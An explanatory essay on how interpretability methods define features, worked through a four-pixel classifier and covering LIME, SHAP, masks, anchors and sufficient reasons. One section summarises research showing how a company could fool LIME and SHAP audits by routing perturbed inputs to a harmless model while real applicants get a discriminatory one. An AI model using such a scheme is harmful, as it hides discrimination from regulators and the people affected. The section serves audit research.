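# What Counts as a Feature in AI Interpretability, from Pixel Patches to Sets of Inputs

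## What an explanation needs from a feature

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain why a trained model produces its outputs. An explanation has to be made of units of some kind. A doctor who asks why a program flagged an X-ray might get a highlighted region, a short rule, or the name of a property such as "irregular border", and researchers call all of these "features". They also use the word for things a doctor would not see, such as patterns in the numbers inside the program.

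Researchers have no generally accepted definition of a feature. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by 29 researchers, lists the unclear nature of features among the field's most significant open questions. Depending on the method, a feature may be a part of the input, a condition that suffices for a prediction, a set of inputs, the answer to a question, a concept that people can name, a direction in a network's internal activity, a neuron, a subspace or a causal variable. Below, "feature" means the unit of an explanation, and "feature space" means all the features that a method allows.

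### A classifier with four pixels

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. The Lamarr Institute's *Classification in Machine Learning* describes classification as a way to pose any question that has a fixed set of answers. The running example is a very small question of this kind. Each input is a row of four pixels, x1 to x4, and each pixel is on (1) or off (0), so there are 16 possible images, all equally likely. An image belongs to class 1 if two neighbouring pixels are on, and to class 0 otherwise. The eight images in class 1 are 1100, 1101, 1110, 1111, 0110, 0111, 0011 and 1011.

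A neural network works out the class in stages, or layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers and turns it into another list. Each position in the new list is a neuron, or unit, and the numbers that appear there for a given input are the layer's activations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, write this as a chain: a(0) is the input, a(l) = f(l)(a(l−1)) is what layer l makes of the layer before it, and the last item in the chain is the output. The four-pixel network has one hidden layer, meaning a layer between input and output, with three units:

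h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
h2 = ReLU(x2 + x3 − 1)
h3 = ReLU(x3 + x4 − 1)

ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0, so h1 is 1 when pixels 1 and 2 are both on and 0 otherwise. The network outputs class 1 when h1 + h2 + h3 is positive, and it classifies all 16 images correctly. For example, the image 1011 produces activations (0, 0, 1) and class 1, while 0101 produces (0, 0, 0) and class 0.

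Each of these hidden units is an AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1. The blog post *Interactive Classification 1* uses logic gates to explain why large networks are hard to understand. An engineer can know exactly how AND and NOT gates work, and that every finite program is some arrangement of them, but still be unable to tell what a program does from its circuit diagram. Similarly, anyone can read off the arithmetic of a single neuron in a large network, but understanding thousands of neurons together requires a different set of terms.

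### Why the vocabulary comes first

The class of the image 1110 can be explained in single pixels or in hidden units. In single pixels, pixel 2 matters most, because switching it off alone changes the output, while switching off pixel 1 or pixel 3 alone does not. In hidden units, h1 and h2 are both active, and either would have been enough. Both explanations are true, but the first has one critical feature and the second has two interchangeable ones, only because they use different features.

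Sokol and Flach (2020) write in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations* that the representation behind an explanation "defines the question that the explanation answers". The representation might consist of segments of a photograph, words of a sentence, or ranges of a number such as age. Sokol and Flach complain that designers of explanation tools often adopt this choice from earlier work without much thought.

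The way a feature is represented can greatly change an explanation. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) explained a classifier's income prediction for one person in US census data. They used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the input features by averaging what each one adds to every combination of the others. Age ranked first, with a weight of 0.99. When they grouped ages into 12 brackets of equal width and ran SHAP again without changing the classifier, age fell to fifth, with a weight of 0.37. In other runs, merging White and Black people, or White and Asian people, into a single category could reduce the importance of race almost to zero. A lender could use such steps to hide discrimination without retraining its model.

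That one person is a dramatic case. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, ran a similar test on 120 people from older census data and controlled for noise by measuring how much the scores change when the explainer runs again on the same input. SHAP's score for age changed by more than that under all six ways of binning. The score from LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour near one input, did so under only two. The ranking of the features hardly changed with either method. Patel also proved that for KernelSHAP, the variant in the test, binning the ages is mathematically the same as giving the original model a rounded age and comparing it with other people's rounded ages. Some of the change in scores may therefore come from the changed input, and the experiment cannot separate that from the effect of the changed vocabulary.

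For images, the corresponding choice is how to divide the picture into segments. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, assembled more than 300 explanation pipelines from interchangeable parts. They scored each one by hiding pixels in order of their supposed importance and tracking the prediction. With thousands of random samples per image, four well-known formulas for computing importance scored similarly, between 24.0 and 25.8 percent, while how the image was segmented made a significant difference. With only 50 random samples, the formulas differed more and all scored lower, two at 16.0 percent and two at 6.8 percent.

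A suitable word may also not exist yet. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) treats explanation as communication between people and machines whose concepts differ, and argues that people will have to coin new words for some of what machines have learned. Its example is move 37 in the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised experts, and Hewitt and colleagues suspect that it followed a general pattern human players had never thought of. If they are right, an explanation that uses only existing words will leave things out, however carefully someone computes the scores.

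### Where a feature lives, who chooses it, and what makes it good

Definitions of a feature differ on three matters that are easy to run together.

An explanation needs a feature to have a location. A feature can be in the input, as a region of a picture or a word in a sentence; in the data, as a collection of inputs that have something in common; or in the network, as something about its activations. In the four-pixel case, "pixels 1 and 2 lit" is two pixel values in the input, the four images 1100, 1101, 1110 and 1111 in the data, and the activation h1 = 1 in the network. This neat match is particular to the example. Sharkey and colleagues note that single neurons in real networks often respond to several different kinds of thing, so a property that is easy to see in the input may have no neuron of its own. Even "in the network" is not very specific, since Joshi and colleagues count four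 different objects there that researchers call features.

The designer of a method often chooses the features by default, using software that splits text at the spaces or cuts a photograph along its edges. Sokol and Flach observe that these automatic segments may mean nothing to a person and that letting users mark out regions usually works better, but a method that needs a person for every image does not scale. For work inside networks, Sharkey and colleagues describe two strategies. In concept-based interpretability, researchers start from a list of concepts and look for the parts of the network that correspond to them. In reverse engineering, they first break the network into components, often with an algorithm, and then try to find out what each component does. A list can contain only concepts that somebody thought of. For example, researchers understood only in retrospect that a small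 network had learned to add numbers modulo a fixed value, as on a clock face, by using Fourier transforms, a technique for breaking signals into waves. Hardly anyone would have listed that technique beforehand. An algorithm isn't limited to concepts people have thought of, but it can return components that nobody has a name for.

Finally, definitions differ in whether they set a standard of quality for features. Some set none. Joshi and colleagues, for example, count any subspace of a layer's representation (roughly, any line or plane through the space of possible values) as a feature, and would test experimentally whether it means anything to a person. Most other definitions require a feature to be informative (knowing about it helps one guess the class), decisive (changing it changes what the model does), or understandable to people.

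Informative features are easy to mistake for decisive ones, because in simple cases the same features are both. Suppose the four-pixel camera had a fifth pixel, not connected to the network, that lit up whenever a neighbouring pair did. It would predict the class perfectly, but switching it on or off would not change the network's output. *Interactive Classification 1* includes a similar case from practice, an image classifier that recognised boats mostly by the water. The hull is excellent evidence of a boat, but this model made little use of it. Joshi and colleagues give an example from BERT, a language model. A simple classifier can read a word's part of speech from BERT's activations with more than 97 percent accuracy, yet when researchers removed the information that such classifiers use, BERT predicted words almost as well as before.

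The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes the same distinction for methods that score each input feature. Most of these scores measure association relative to some reference set of inputs, and they become causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a feature as a structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it.

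One has to ask people whether they understand a feature. In the questionnaire from *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026), raters say whether they know what a feature such as "Credit Score" measures, understand its units and can tell a high value from a low one. Separate questions cover importance and fairness. Separating them seems right, since a person can understand "postcode" and still object to its use in a loan decision.

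### Precision, coverage and mutual information

Of the three standards, informativeness is the easiest to put into numbers. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, explain predictions with rules and judge each rule by two quantities. Their example is the sentence "This movie is not bad", which a model labels as positive. The rule is that the words "not" and "bad" both occur. Its precision is the share of similar sentences with both words that the model also labels positive, and its coverage is the share of all the sentences under consideration to which the rule applies. For any feature F and the class c that it should support:

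coverage(F) = P(x contains F)
precision(F) = P(x has class c, given that x contains F)

In the four-pixel case, "pixel 2 lit" holds for 8 of the 16 images, so its coverage is 0.5. Six of those eight belong to class 1, so its precision for class 1 is 0.75. Also requiring pixel 1 to be lit raises the precision to 1, because every such image contains a pair, but it leaves only four images, which halves the coverage to 0.25. In general, extra conditions tend to make a feature more reliable and never increase the number of inputs it covers.

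"Has class c" can refer to the class that the model predicts, as in Ribeiro and colleagues, or to the true class, as in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022). The two agree for a network that is never wrong. If the four-pixel network wrongly output class 0 on 1100, "pixels 1 and 2 lit" would still have a precision of 1 for the true class, but its precision for the model's prediction would drop to 0.75.

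Mutual information measures how many bits knowing one thing removes from the uncertainty about another. The uncertainty about a class with probability p is its entropy,

H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p),

which is 1 bit for an even split and 0 when the answer is certain. Before anyone looks at a pixel, the class has an entropy of 1 bit, since eight images fall on each side. Learning that pixel 2 is on leaves a split of six to two, with an entropy of 0.81 bits. Learning that it is off leaves two to six, also 0.81. On average the pixel has removed 0.19 bits.

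If the pair "pixels 1 and 2 lit" is present, as it is a quarter of the time, the class is certain. If it is absent, 12 images remain, four of them in class 1, and the entropy is 0.92 bits. The average remaining entropy is 0.75 × 0.92 = 0.69 bits, so the mutual information is 0.31 bits. Wäldchen and colleagues use the term differently. They count only the case in which the feature is present, and by that measure the same pair provides a full bit. Their version suits settings where someone shows a feature as evidence for a class. The standard, averaged version, used in the table, also takes account of how little we learn from the feature's absence.

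| Feature | Images that contain it | Coverage | Precision for class 1 | Mutual information with the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 lit | 8 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.05 bits |
| Pixel 2 lit | 8 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.19 bits |
| Pixels 1 and 2 lit | 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.31 bits |
| Any neighbouring pair lit | 8 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 bit |

### Which of these is the feature?

A lit pair anywhere in the image doesn't explain how the network detects class 1, because it is the definition of the class, even though it looks like the obvious choice on these figures. No hidden unit represents it either. The sum h1 + h2 + h3 comes close, but it counts neighbouring pairs, giving 2 for 1110 and 3 for 1111, and only the final test for a positive sum turns that count into a yes or no.

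A single lit pixel is the simplest candidate for a feature, since pixels are what the network receives, but no single lit pixel is enough to guarantee class 1, because 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001 all belong to class 0. A lit pair at a fixed position does guarantee class 1, and it matches a hidden unit exactly. However, an explanation that uses such pairs treats 1100 and 0011 as unrelated cases and doesn't show that they are in class 1 for the same sort of reason.

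## Features as parts of the input

In the simplest definition, a feature is a part of the network's input, such as a pixel, a patch of neighbouring pixels or a word. An explanation identifies the features that mattered for a particular prediction. This selection is a mask, and the explainer keeps the selected parts of the input and hides or replaces the rest.

Treating features as parts of the input has two big practical advantages. Many of the methods only require submitting altered inputs and reading the outputs, so an auditor can use them on a model whose owner won't reveal how it works inside. Anyone can also look at what the mask kept. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, which introduced LIME, deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it took snow as the sign of a wolf. They showed ten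 of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, ten students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing the patches that LIME picked out, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The same students answered both times, so a second look may explain some of the change, but probably not most of it.

Words can be features in the same way. Ribeiro and colleagues also explained a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 percent accuracy. The word "Posting" was among those that counted most, although it comes from the message header and has nothing to do with either topic.

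### Finding a mask by optimisation

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, treat the choice of a mask as an optimisation problem. The mask m gives every pixel u a number between 0 and 1, where 1 leaves the pixel alone and 0 removes it, usually by heavy blurring. In what they call the deletion game, the aim is to minimise

λ Σ (1 − m(u)) + f_c(x altered by m),

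where f_c is the network's score for class c. The first term is a charge for every pixel deleted and the second is the score that remains. The program computes how a small change to each entry of the mask would affect this total, adjusts the mask accordingly, and repeats this 300 times. It ends with a small region whose blurring stops the network from recognising the object. The preservation game looks for the smallest region that keeps the score high on its own.

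The two games can select different pixels. For the four-pixel image 1110, with hidden pixels set to 0, deleting pixel 2 alone changes the class. Preserving the class requires keeping two pixels, either 1 and 2 or 2 and 3.

An unconstrained optimiser tends to find masks that exploit quirks of the network. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, a mask of fine swirls along the rim of a cup stopped the network from recognising the cup. They therefore optimise a coarse mask of 28 by 28 cells, penalise abrupt changes in it, and shift the image slightly at random during the search. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) removes the balancing weight λ. It fixes the mask's area, finds the best mask of that size, and then looks for the smallest area that still reaches a required score.

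For a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon. Fong and Vedaldi checked this by editing the picture, and hiding the spoon lowered the score more than hiding the jar of sauce. They suspect that the training pictures for this class contained more spoons than jars. However, the method needs the network's gradients, so it lacks the first of the two advantages.

### LIME and superpixels

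LIME needs no gradients. It starts by cutting the photograph into superpixels, which are patches of similar colour or brightness, usually contiguous. According to *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021), the default tool for this is an algorithm named quickshift, and in the text version each distinct word takes the place of a superpixel. LIME then proceeds as follows:

1. It greys out random sets of superpixels to make many variants of the image.
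2. It runs the classifier on every variant and records the score for the class in question.
3. It gives each variant z a weight of exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original x, so that variants close to the original count for more.
4. It fits a linear model that predicts the score from which superpixels are visible, and allows only a few of them a weight other than zero.

Those few weights are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model labels every sepia photograph "retro", no set of superpixels can explain why, because the whole photograph is sepia.

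LIME is still widely used, and its first step still causes problems. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) applied LIME to a classifier of scanned invoices, budgets and forms. They ran it repeatedly on the same page and measured how well the rankings of regions agreed, with 1 for perfect agreement. Quickshift's superpixels scored 0.43, boxes drawn around the text 0.93, and a four-by-four grid 0.98. The text boxes also showed that the classifier relied on identification codes printed on the pages, a known flaw of this dataset that the superpixels often obscured.

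Part of the gain in agreement may come from having fewer regions to rank, since the finest grid with text boxes scored 0.62, below the 0.79 of SLIC, another superpixel algorithm. Even with the best segmentation, LIME's linear model accounted for only about 57 percent of the variation in the classifier's scores.

### Sharing out a prediction with Shapley values

LIME's designers chose its weighting of variants by rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, turned to Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide a payoff fairly among players. Here the players are the n parts of the input. A coalition S is a set of parts that are known, and v(S) is the prediction one would expect from those parts alone. Part i receives

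φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i added) − v(S)],

summed over all coalitions S that lack i. In other words, one reveals the parts one at a time in a random order, credits each with the change it makes, and averages over every possible order.

For the image 1100, let v(S) be the probability of class 1 given the pixels in S. With no pixels known, this probability is 1/2.

| Known pixels of 1100 | Probability of class 1, in the same order |
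|---|---|
| 1; 2; 3; 4 | 5/8; 3/4; 1/4; 3/8 |
| 1 and 2; 1 and 3; 1 and 4 | 1; 1/2; 1/2 |
| 2 and 3; 2 and 4; 3 and 4 | 1/2; 3/4; 1/4 |
| all but 4; all but 3; all but 2; all but 1 | 1; 1; 1/2; 1/2 |
| all four | 1 |

Revealing pixel 1 first raises the probability by 1/8. The average increase is 5/24 when it is revealed second, 1/3 when it is third, and 1/2 when it is last. Pixel 1's Shapley value is the average of these four figures, 7/24. The same calculation gives 3/8 for pixel 2, −1/8 for pixel 3 and −1/24 for pixel 4. The last two are negative because learning that a pixel is off makes a lit pair less likely. The four values add up to 1/2, the difference between the starting probability of 1/2 and the final probability of 1.

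Dividing the same image into two patches, pixels 1–2 and pixels 3–4, leaves only two orders. The first patch adds 1/2 if it comes first and 3/4 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 5/8, and the second patch gets −1/8. But the separate values of pixels 1 and 2 add up to 7/24 + 3/8 = 2/3. The answer changed even though only the segmentation is different, because the pixel-by-pixel calculation includes orders that split a patch, for example by revealing pixel 3 between pixels 1 and 2. A theorem in *groupShapley* (2021), which proposes Shapley values for groups of features, gives conditions under which a group's value equals the sum of its members' values. Those conditions don't hold here, since what a pixel adds depends on pixels in the other patch.

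Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores must add up to the prediction, absent parts must get zero, and a part's score must not fall if the model changes so that the part contributes at least as much in every coalition. That sounds as if it should settle the matter, but the theorem takes for granted both the division into parts and a rule for what the model receives when a part is missing. (Later impossibility results for attribution belong to "How the choice of features changes what can be guaranteed".)

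The number of coalitions doubles with every extra part, so calculating Shapley values exactly soon becomes impractical. KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's approximation, samples coalitions and fits a linear model, much as LIME does. It weights the coalitions so that the model's coefficients approach the Shapley values.

Newer methods also try to avoid using a single patch size. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026) presents WaFR, a method for explaining classifiers of microscope slides with one to 5.5 billion pixels. WaFR divides the slide into 16 squares, replaces each in turn with a coarse, blocky version, and subdivides only those whose replacement substantially lowers the classifier's tumour score. It ran the classifier a median of 176 times per slide. Danese et al. scored each method by how reliably it ranked tumour patches above healthy ones, where 0.5 is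 chance and 1 is perfect. WaFR reached 0.949, against 0.778 for KernelSHAP and 0.744 for LIME. The older method h-Shap, which also subdivides, reached 0.922, and WaFR's lead over it was not statistically significant. These scores measure how well each method locates the tumour, so they show how well it explains the classifier only if the classifier relies on the tumour.

Danese and colleagues also warn that such a search can miss redundant evidence. In the four-pixel image 1111, for example, hiding either half by setting its pixels to 0 leaves a lit pair in the other half, so neither half appears to matter.

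### Parts that are not pixels

A part of the input can be a pattern across several pixels rather than a place in the picture. An image can be written as a sum of simple patterns called wavelets, each with its own position and scale, and a coefficient for each pattern records how much of it the image contains. For example, the four-pixel image 1100 is half of the uniform pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) plus half of the contrast pattern (1, 1, −1, −1). These two coefficients describe the image completely, and each applies to all four pixels.

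*Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers* (Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) applies the mask to these coefficients. Its method, CartoonX, replaces the hidden coefficients with random noise that has the same average and spread as the coefficients at that scale. It adjusts the mask over 2,000 steps to keep as few coefficients as possible while leaving the classifier's output nearly unchanged. CartoonX then converts the mask back into a picture, which looks like a simplified, partly blurred version of the original.

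In a CartoonX picture, a large smooth area takes only a few coefficients and an edge takes many, so any fine detail that survives was probably important to the classifier. One therefore shouldn't read the picture as a heat map. In one example, a network labelled a photograph of a man holding a dog as "diaper". The man in the CartoonX picture seems to be holding a baby, which suggests that the network associated the pose with babies and babies with diapers. A mask on pixels could have highlighted the man's arms but would hardly have shown the resemblance to a baby. Like gradient methods, CartoonX needs gradients, but it is also slow, taking about 45 seconds per image in a test where a common gradient method took half a second.

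A follow-up paper, *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022), found that CartoonX leaves blurry areas that are hard to interpret. It added a penalty that removes these areas and replaced wavelets with shearlets, elongated patterns that represent edges more efficiently. It also proved that masking the shearlet coefficients of a continuous image cannot create an edge that the original lacked. The theorem covers the picture shown to the user, but not the noise added to that picture for the classifier during the search.

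### What to put in place of the missing parts

Most classifiers can't accept an image with holes in it, so all these methods have to fill in the hidden parts. The probabilities in the table for 1100 amount to filling the hidden pixels at random. This is exactly right for the four-pixel camera, because all 16 images are equally likely. If we set hidden pixels to 0 instead, a coalition has the value 1 when it contains both pixel 1 and pixel 2, and 0 otherwise. The Shapley values become 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0, and the evidence against class 1 in pixels 3 and 4 disappears.

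Filling can also create patterns that were not in the image. The image 1010 has no lit pair, but if a mask keeps pixels 1 and 3 and sets the others to 1, the network receives 1111 and outputs class 1. *Interactive Classification 1* gives an example with a photograph of a bird. The optimiser's mask traced the outline of a bird's head inside the plain black wing. The filling was independent of the visible pixels, so it differed from the remaining black and made the outline visible, and the classifier output "bird".

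The obvious remedy is to fill the gap with something plausible. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) proposes a version of LIME that replaces the grey with the output of a generator, a network trained to complete images. In the bird photograph, a good generator would probably have painted the rest of the wing black, and the head would have vanished.

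But a generator can hide which part of the image the classifier relies on. With the classifier that recognises boats by the water, a mask might keep the boat and hide everything else. The generator has learned from similar photographs that boats come with water, so it fills the hidden area with water. The classifier responds to that water, but the explanation attributes the response to the boat. Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues rejected generators for CartoonX for this reason, even though this made the images less realistic.

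It is also hard to check whether a generator is good enough. *Interactive Classification 1* estimates that once a mask fixes more than about 20 pixels of a photograph from ImageNet, a large standard collection, probably no other photograph there has the same values at those pixels, so there is nothing to compare the generator's guesses with. The post proposes to stop modelling the data and instead have opposing players exchange masks in a game, as discussed in "Features as sets of inputs".

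### How to hide a discriminatory model

The filled-in inputs are also a security problem. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, imagine a company that wants to use a discriminatory model and has to let a regulator examine it from outside. The regulator uses LIME or SHAP, and so the explanation rests mostly on altered inputs, many of which look nothing like real people's records. The company can exploit this by combining two models:

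e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data, and ψ(x) otherwise.

Here f is the discriminatory model and ψ a harmless one. Slack and colleagues altered real records as LIME or SHAP would, then trained an ordinary classifier to tell the altered records from the real ones. Real applicants then get the discriminatory model's decisions, while the regulator's tool mostly receives answers from the harmless model.

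The attack was tested on three datasets, with a model f that based its decisions only on race or gender. The table shows how often a harmless feature replaced the sensitive one at the top of the explanation when ψ used a single harmless feature. The last column shows how often the version built against SHAP made the same decision as f on held-out cases.

| Data | f decides by | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled | Same decision as f (SHAP version) |
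|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (risk of reoffending) | Race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | Race | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | Gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The version built to deceive LIME always made the same decisions as f. Deceiving SHAP was harder, since up to a quarter of the decisions changed, and with two harmless features the success rate on COMPAS fell to 67 percent. The attack also depends on reliably recognising altered inputs, so it would fail completely on the four-pixel network, where an altered image is as ordinary as any other.

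One reply is to sample the hidden parts from their distribution given the visible ones. With a perfect model of that distribution, no input would look unusual, so the company's detector would have nothing to detect. *PredDiff* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2021) builds a method on this idea. It draws many plausible replacements for a part, averages the classifier's probability over them, and scores the part by the drop in log probability, measured in bits. The protection depends on the quality of the generator, though, and the water problem remains.

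Even perfect conditional sampling can produce misleading scores. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe a diabetes test in which a patient's blood glucose depends on both diabetes and breakfast. Exact Shapley values count a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes, because the breakfast explains the high glucose. A careless reader might conclude that eating carbohydrates protects against the disease. Martin and Haufe correct the score with a causal diagram, which someone has to supply. Someone might object that the original score accurately describes the model, since a good model should adjust for breakfast. I would call that score wrong only as a statement about diabetes.

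The other reply is to train the model on masked inputs, so that its training data includes inputs with missing parts. Lundberg and Lee describe an older technique that trains a separate model for every subset of the features, which takes 16 models for four pixels but about 10^15 for an image with 50 superpixels. Training a single model on inputs with random parts missing takes less computation, and researchers have done something similar for simple board games. This mainly helps developers who want honest explanations of their own models. A regulator would have to examine the retrained model instead of the one in use, and a dishonest company could still train its model to behave well whenever part of the input is missing.

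## Features as sufficient conditions for a prediction

A mask shows which parts of one input mattered, but not what those parts would do in another input. LIME can give "not" a positive weight in "This movie is not bad", so a reader may wrongly expect "not" to count as praise elsewhere. Another definition avoids this problem by treating a feature as a sufficient condition for the prediction. When an input meets the condition, the model predicts the same class whatever the rest of the input contains. This holds with high probability for an anchor and with certainty for a sufficient reason.

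### Anchors

An anchor, as Ribeiro and colleagues define it, is a rule A made up of conditions that the input x meets, such that

P(f(z) = f(x)) ≥ τ for z drawn from D(z | A).

Here f is the model and D(z | A) is a distribution over altered versions of x that still meet the rule. The probability on the left is the rule's precision, and Ribeiro and colleagues require it to be at least τ = 0.95. Among rules that meet this threshold, they prefer the one with the largest coverage.

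How the program alters x depends on the type of data. In a sentence, it replaces words outside the rule with random words of the same part of speech, favouring words of similar meaning. In a table, it keeps the values named in the rule and takes the rest of the row from real records. In a photograph, it keeps the chosen superpixels and lays another picture over everything else. The resulting photographs look bizarre but can be informative. An image classifier still output "beagle" with over 90 percent confidence when the chosen patches of a dog appeared underwater, in the sky or on a human body. The precision always depends on the distribution of altered inputs, so the problem of filling in missing parts remains.

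The number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of conditions, so the program builds rules gradually. It starts with the empty rule, which applies to every input, and adds one condition at a time, keeping the ten most precise candidates in each round. To reduce calls to the model, it concentrates its samples on the most precise candidate so far and the one that could still be better, since these are the hardest to separate. It stops sampling once the top candidate's precision is very probably within 0.1 of the best. It discards any rule whose coverage is already below that of the best anchor found, because adding conditions can only lower coverage. Most explanations took between a few seconds and a few minutes.

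For the image 1110, no rule with a single condition reaches a precision of 0.95. The best two, "pixel 2 is lit" and "pixel 3 is lit", have a precision of 3/4. In the next round, "pixels 1 and 2 are lit" and "pixels 2 and 3 are lit" each have a precision of 1 and a coverage of 1/4. If the user had asked for a precision of only 0.75, "pixel 2 is lit" would have qualified, with a coverage of 1/2.

An anchor can need many conditions to reach high precision near a decision boundary. In one example, a model gave a man a 57 percent chance of earning over $50,000, and his anchor needed nine of the twelve attributes in his record. A user learns from this that the case was close, but hardly anything about the model's predictions for other people. The Alan Turing Institute's catalogue of explanation techniques warns that the search may find no anchor if the required precision is too high, and that numbers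 such as age must first be cut into ranges, which can introduce arbitrary thresholds.

### Can people use anchors?

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether explanations help people predict what a model will do. The participants were 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. For a model of income and a model of re-arrest after prison, the students looked at ten predictions, then saw one explanation and later a second. In each round, they predicted the model's output for ten new cases or answered "I don't know". For a system that answers questions about pictures, they predicted its answers to 20 questions before and after seeing explanations. Each student used LIME for one task of each kind and anchors for the other. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, excluding "I don't know" answers.

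| Task | No explanation | One from LIME | One anchor | Two from LIME | Two anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54.8 | 68.3 | 100.0 | 89.9 | 87.4 |
| Re-arrest | 83.1 | 98.1 | 97.8 | 72.9 | 95.8 |
| Questions, first picture | 61.5 | 57.5 | 93.0 | – | – |
| Questions, second picture | 68.4 | 76.3 | 98.9 | – | – |

Anchors gave more consistent results, and students needed less time per prediction with them (13 seconds against 28.5 in the income task after one explanation). But students made a prediction for only 43 percent of the income cases after one anchor, compared with 89 percent after one LIME explanation. That works out to roughly 61 percent of all cases right and 28 percent wrong with LIME, against 43 percent right and none wrong with an anchor. I think anchors are clearly better where a confident mistake would do serious harm. Where a guess does no harm, LIME may be more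 useful because students can answer more cases with it.

Anchors can be narrow. In experiments with simulated users, their average precision was between 93 and 100 percent across nine combinations of model and dataset, but their average coverage ranged from 1 to 29 percent.

### Sufficient reasons

A set S of input values is sufficient for x if it guarantees the prediction without exception, meaning that f(y) = f(x) for every input y that agrees with x on S. A sufficient set is a sufficient reason if dropping any one value would break that guarantee. In *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, Darwiche and Hirth (2020) develop a theory of such reasons for classifiers with yes-or-no inputs. Other researchers call sufficient reasons prime implicants or abductive explanations.

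The image 1110 has two sufficient reasons: pixels 1 and 2 are lit, and pixels 2 and 3 are lit. These are the same two rules that the anchor search found, and the hidden units h1 and h2 detect the same pairs. Dark pixels can also be reasons, as in the image 0101, which belongs to class 0 because pixels 1 and 3 are off, ruling out all three neighbouring pairs.

Darwiche and Hirth use sufficient reasons to look for bias, meaning decisions that depend on a protected feature such as race. Suppose pixel 1 were protected. The decision on 1110 is unbiased, because switching pixel 1 off leaves the class unchanged. But pixel 1 belongs to one of the sufficient reasons for that decision, and a sufficient reason contains no unnecessary pixels, so switching pixel 1 off must change the class of some other image, such as 1100. An auditor can therefore sometimes prove that a classifier is biased by examining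 one of its unbiased decisions.

The standard way to find a sufficient reason starts with every value fixed and tries to free one at a time. After each attempt, a program called a verifier checks whether the class can now change. For 1110, in order from left to right:

1. Free pixel 1. The only new image is 0110, which is in class 1, so pixel 1 stays free.
2. Free pixel 2 as well. This allows 0010, which is in class 0, so pixel 2 has to stay fixed.
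3. Free pixel 3 instead. This allows 0100, also in class 0, so pixel 3 has to stay fixed.
4. Free pixel 4. With pixels 2 and 3 lit the class can't change, so pixel 4 stays free.

The result is "pixels 2 and 3 are lit". Starting with pixel 3 would have led to "pixels 1 and 2 are lit". The order can also affect the size of the result, because a set from which no input can be removed isn't necessarily the smallest possible. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three inputs in which fixing inputs 2 and 3 is enough and neither can be dropped, but fixing input 1 alone is also enough.

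For a network this small, the verifier could simply try every image. For larger ones it translates the network into constraints for a solver. Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Slice and Explain*, describe a common translation. In the four-pixel network, the first hidden unit becomes

x1 + x2 − 1 = h1 − s1,

where h1 and s1 can't be negative and an extra on-off variable forces one of them to be 0. The solver searches for pixel values that satisfy all such constraints, leave the fixed pixels alone and make h1 + h2 + h3 equal to 0. Any solution is a counterexample. A proof that no solution exists is a guarantee that the class can't change.

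### Allowing a small chance of error

Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2021), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions*, study a probabilistic version. They first circulated the work as *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (2019). A set S is δ-relevant for x if

P(f(y) = f(x), given that y agrees with x on S) ≥ δ,

where each remaining value is on or off with equal probability. The aim is to find the smallest such set. For 1110, no pixels are necessary up to δ = 1/2, one is enough up to 3/4, and anything higher takes two. This is nearly the definition of an anchor, with a fixed distribution and with size in place of coverage. In the four-pixel case the two aims coincide, since every extra pixel halves the coverage.

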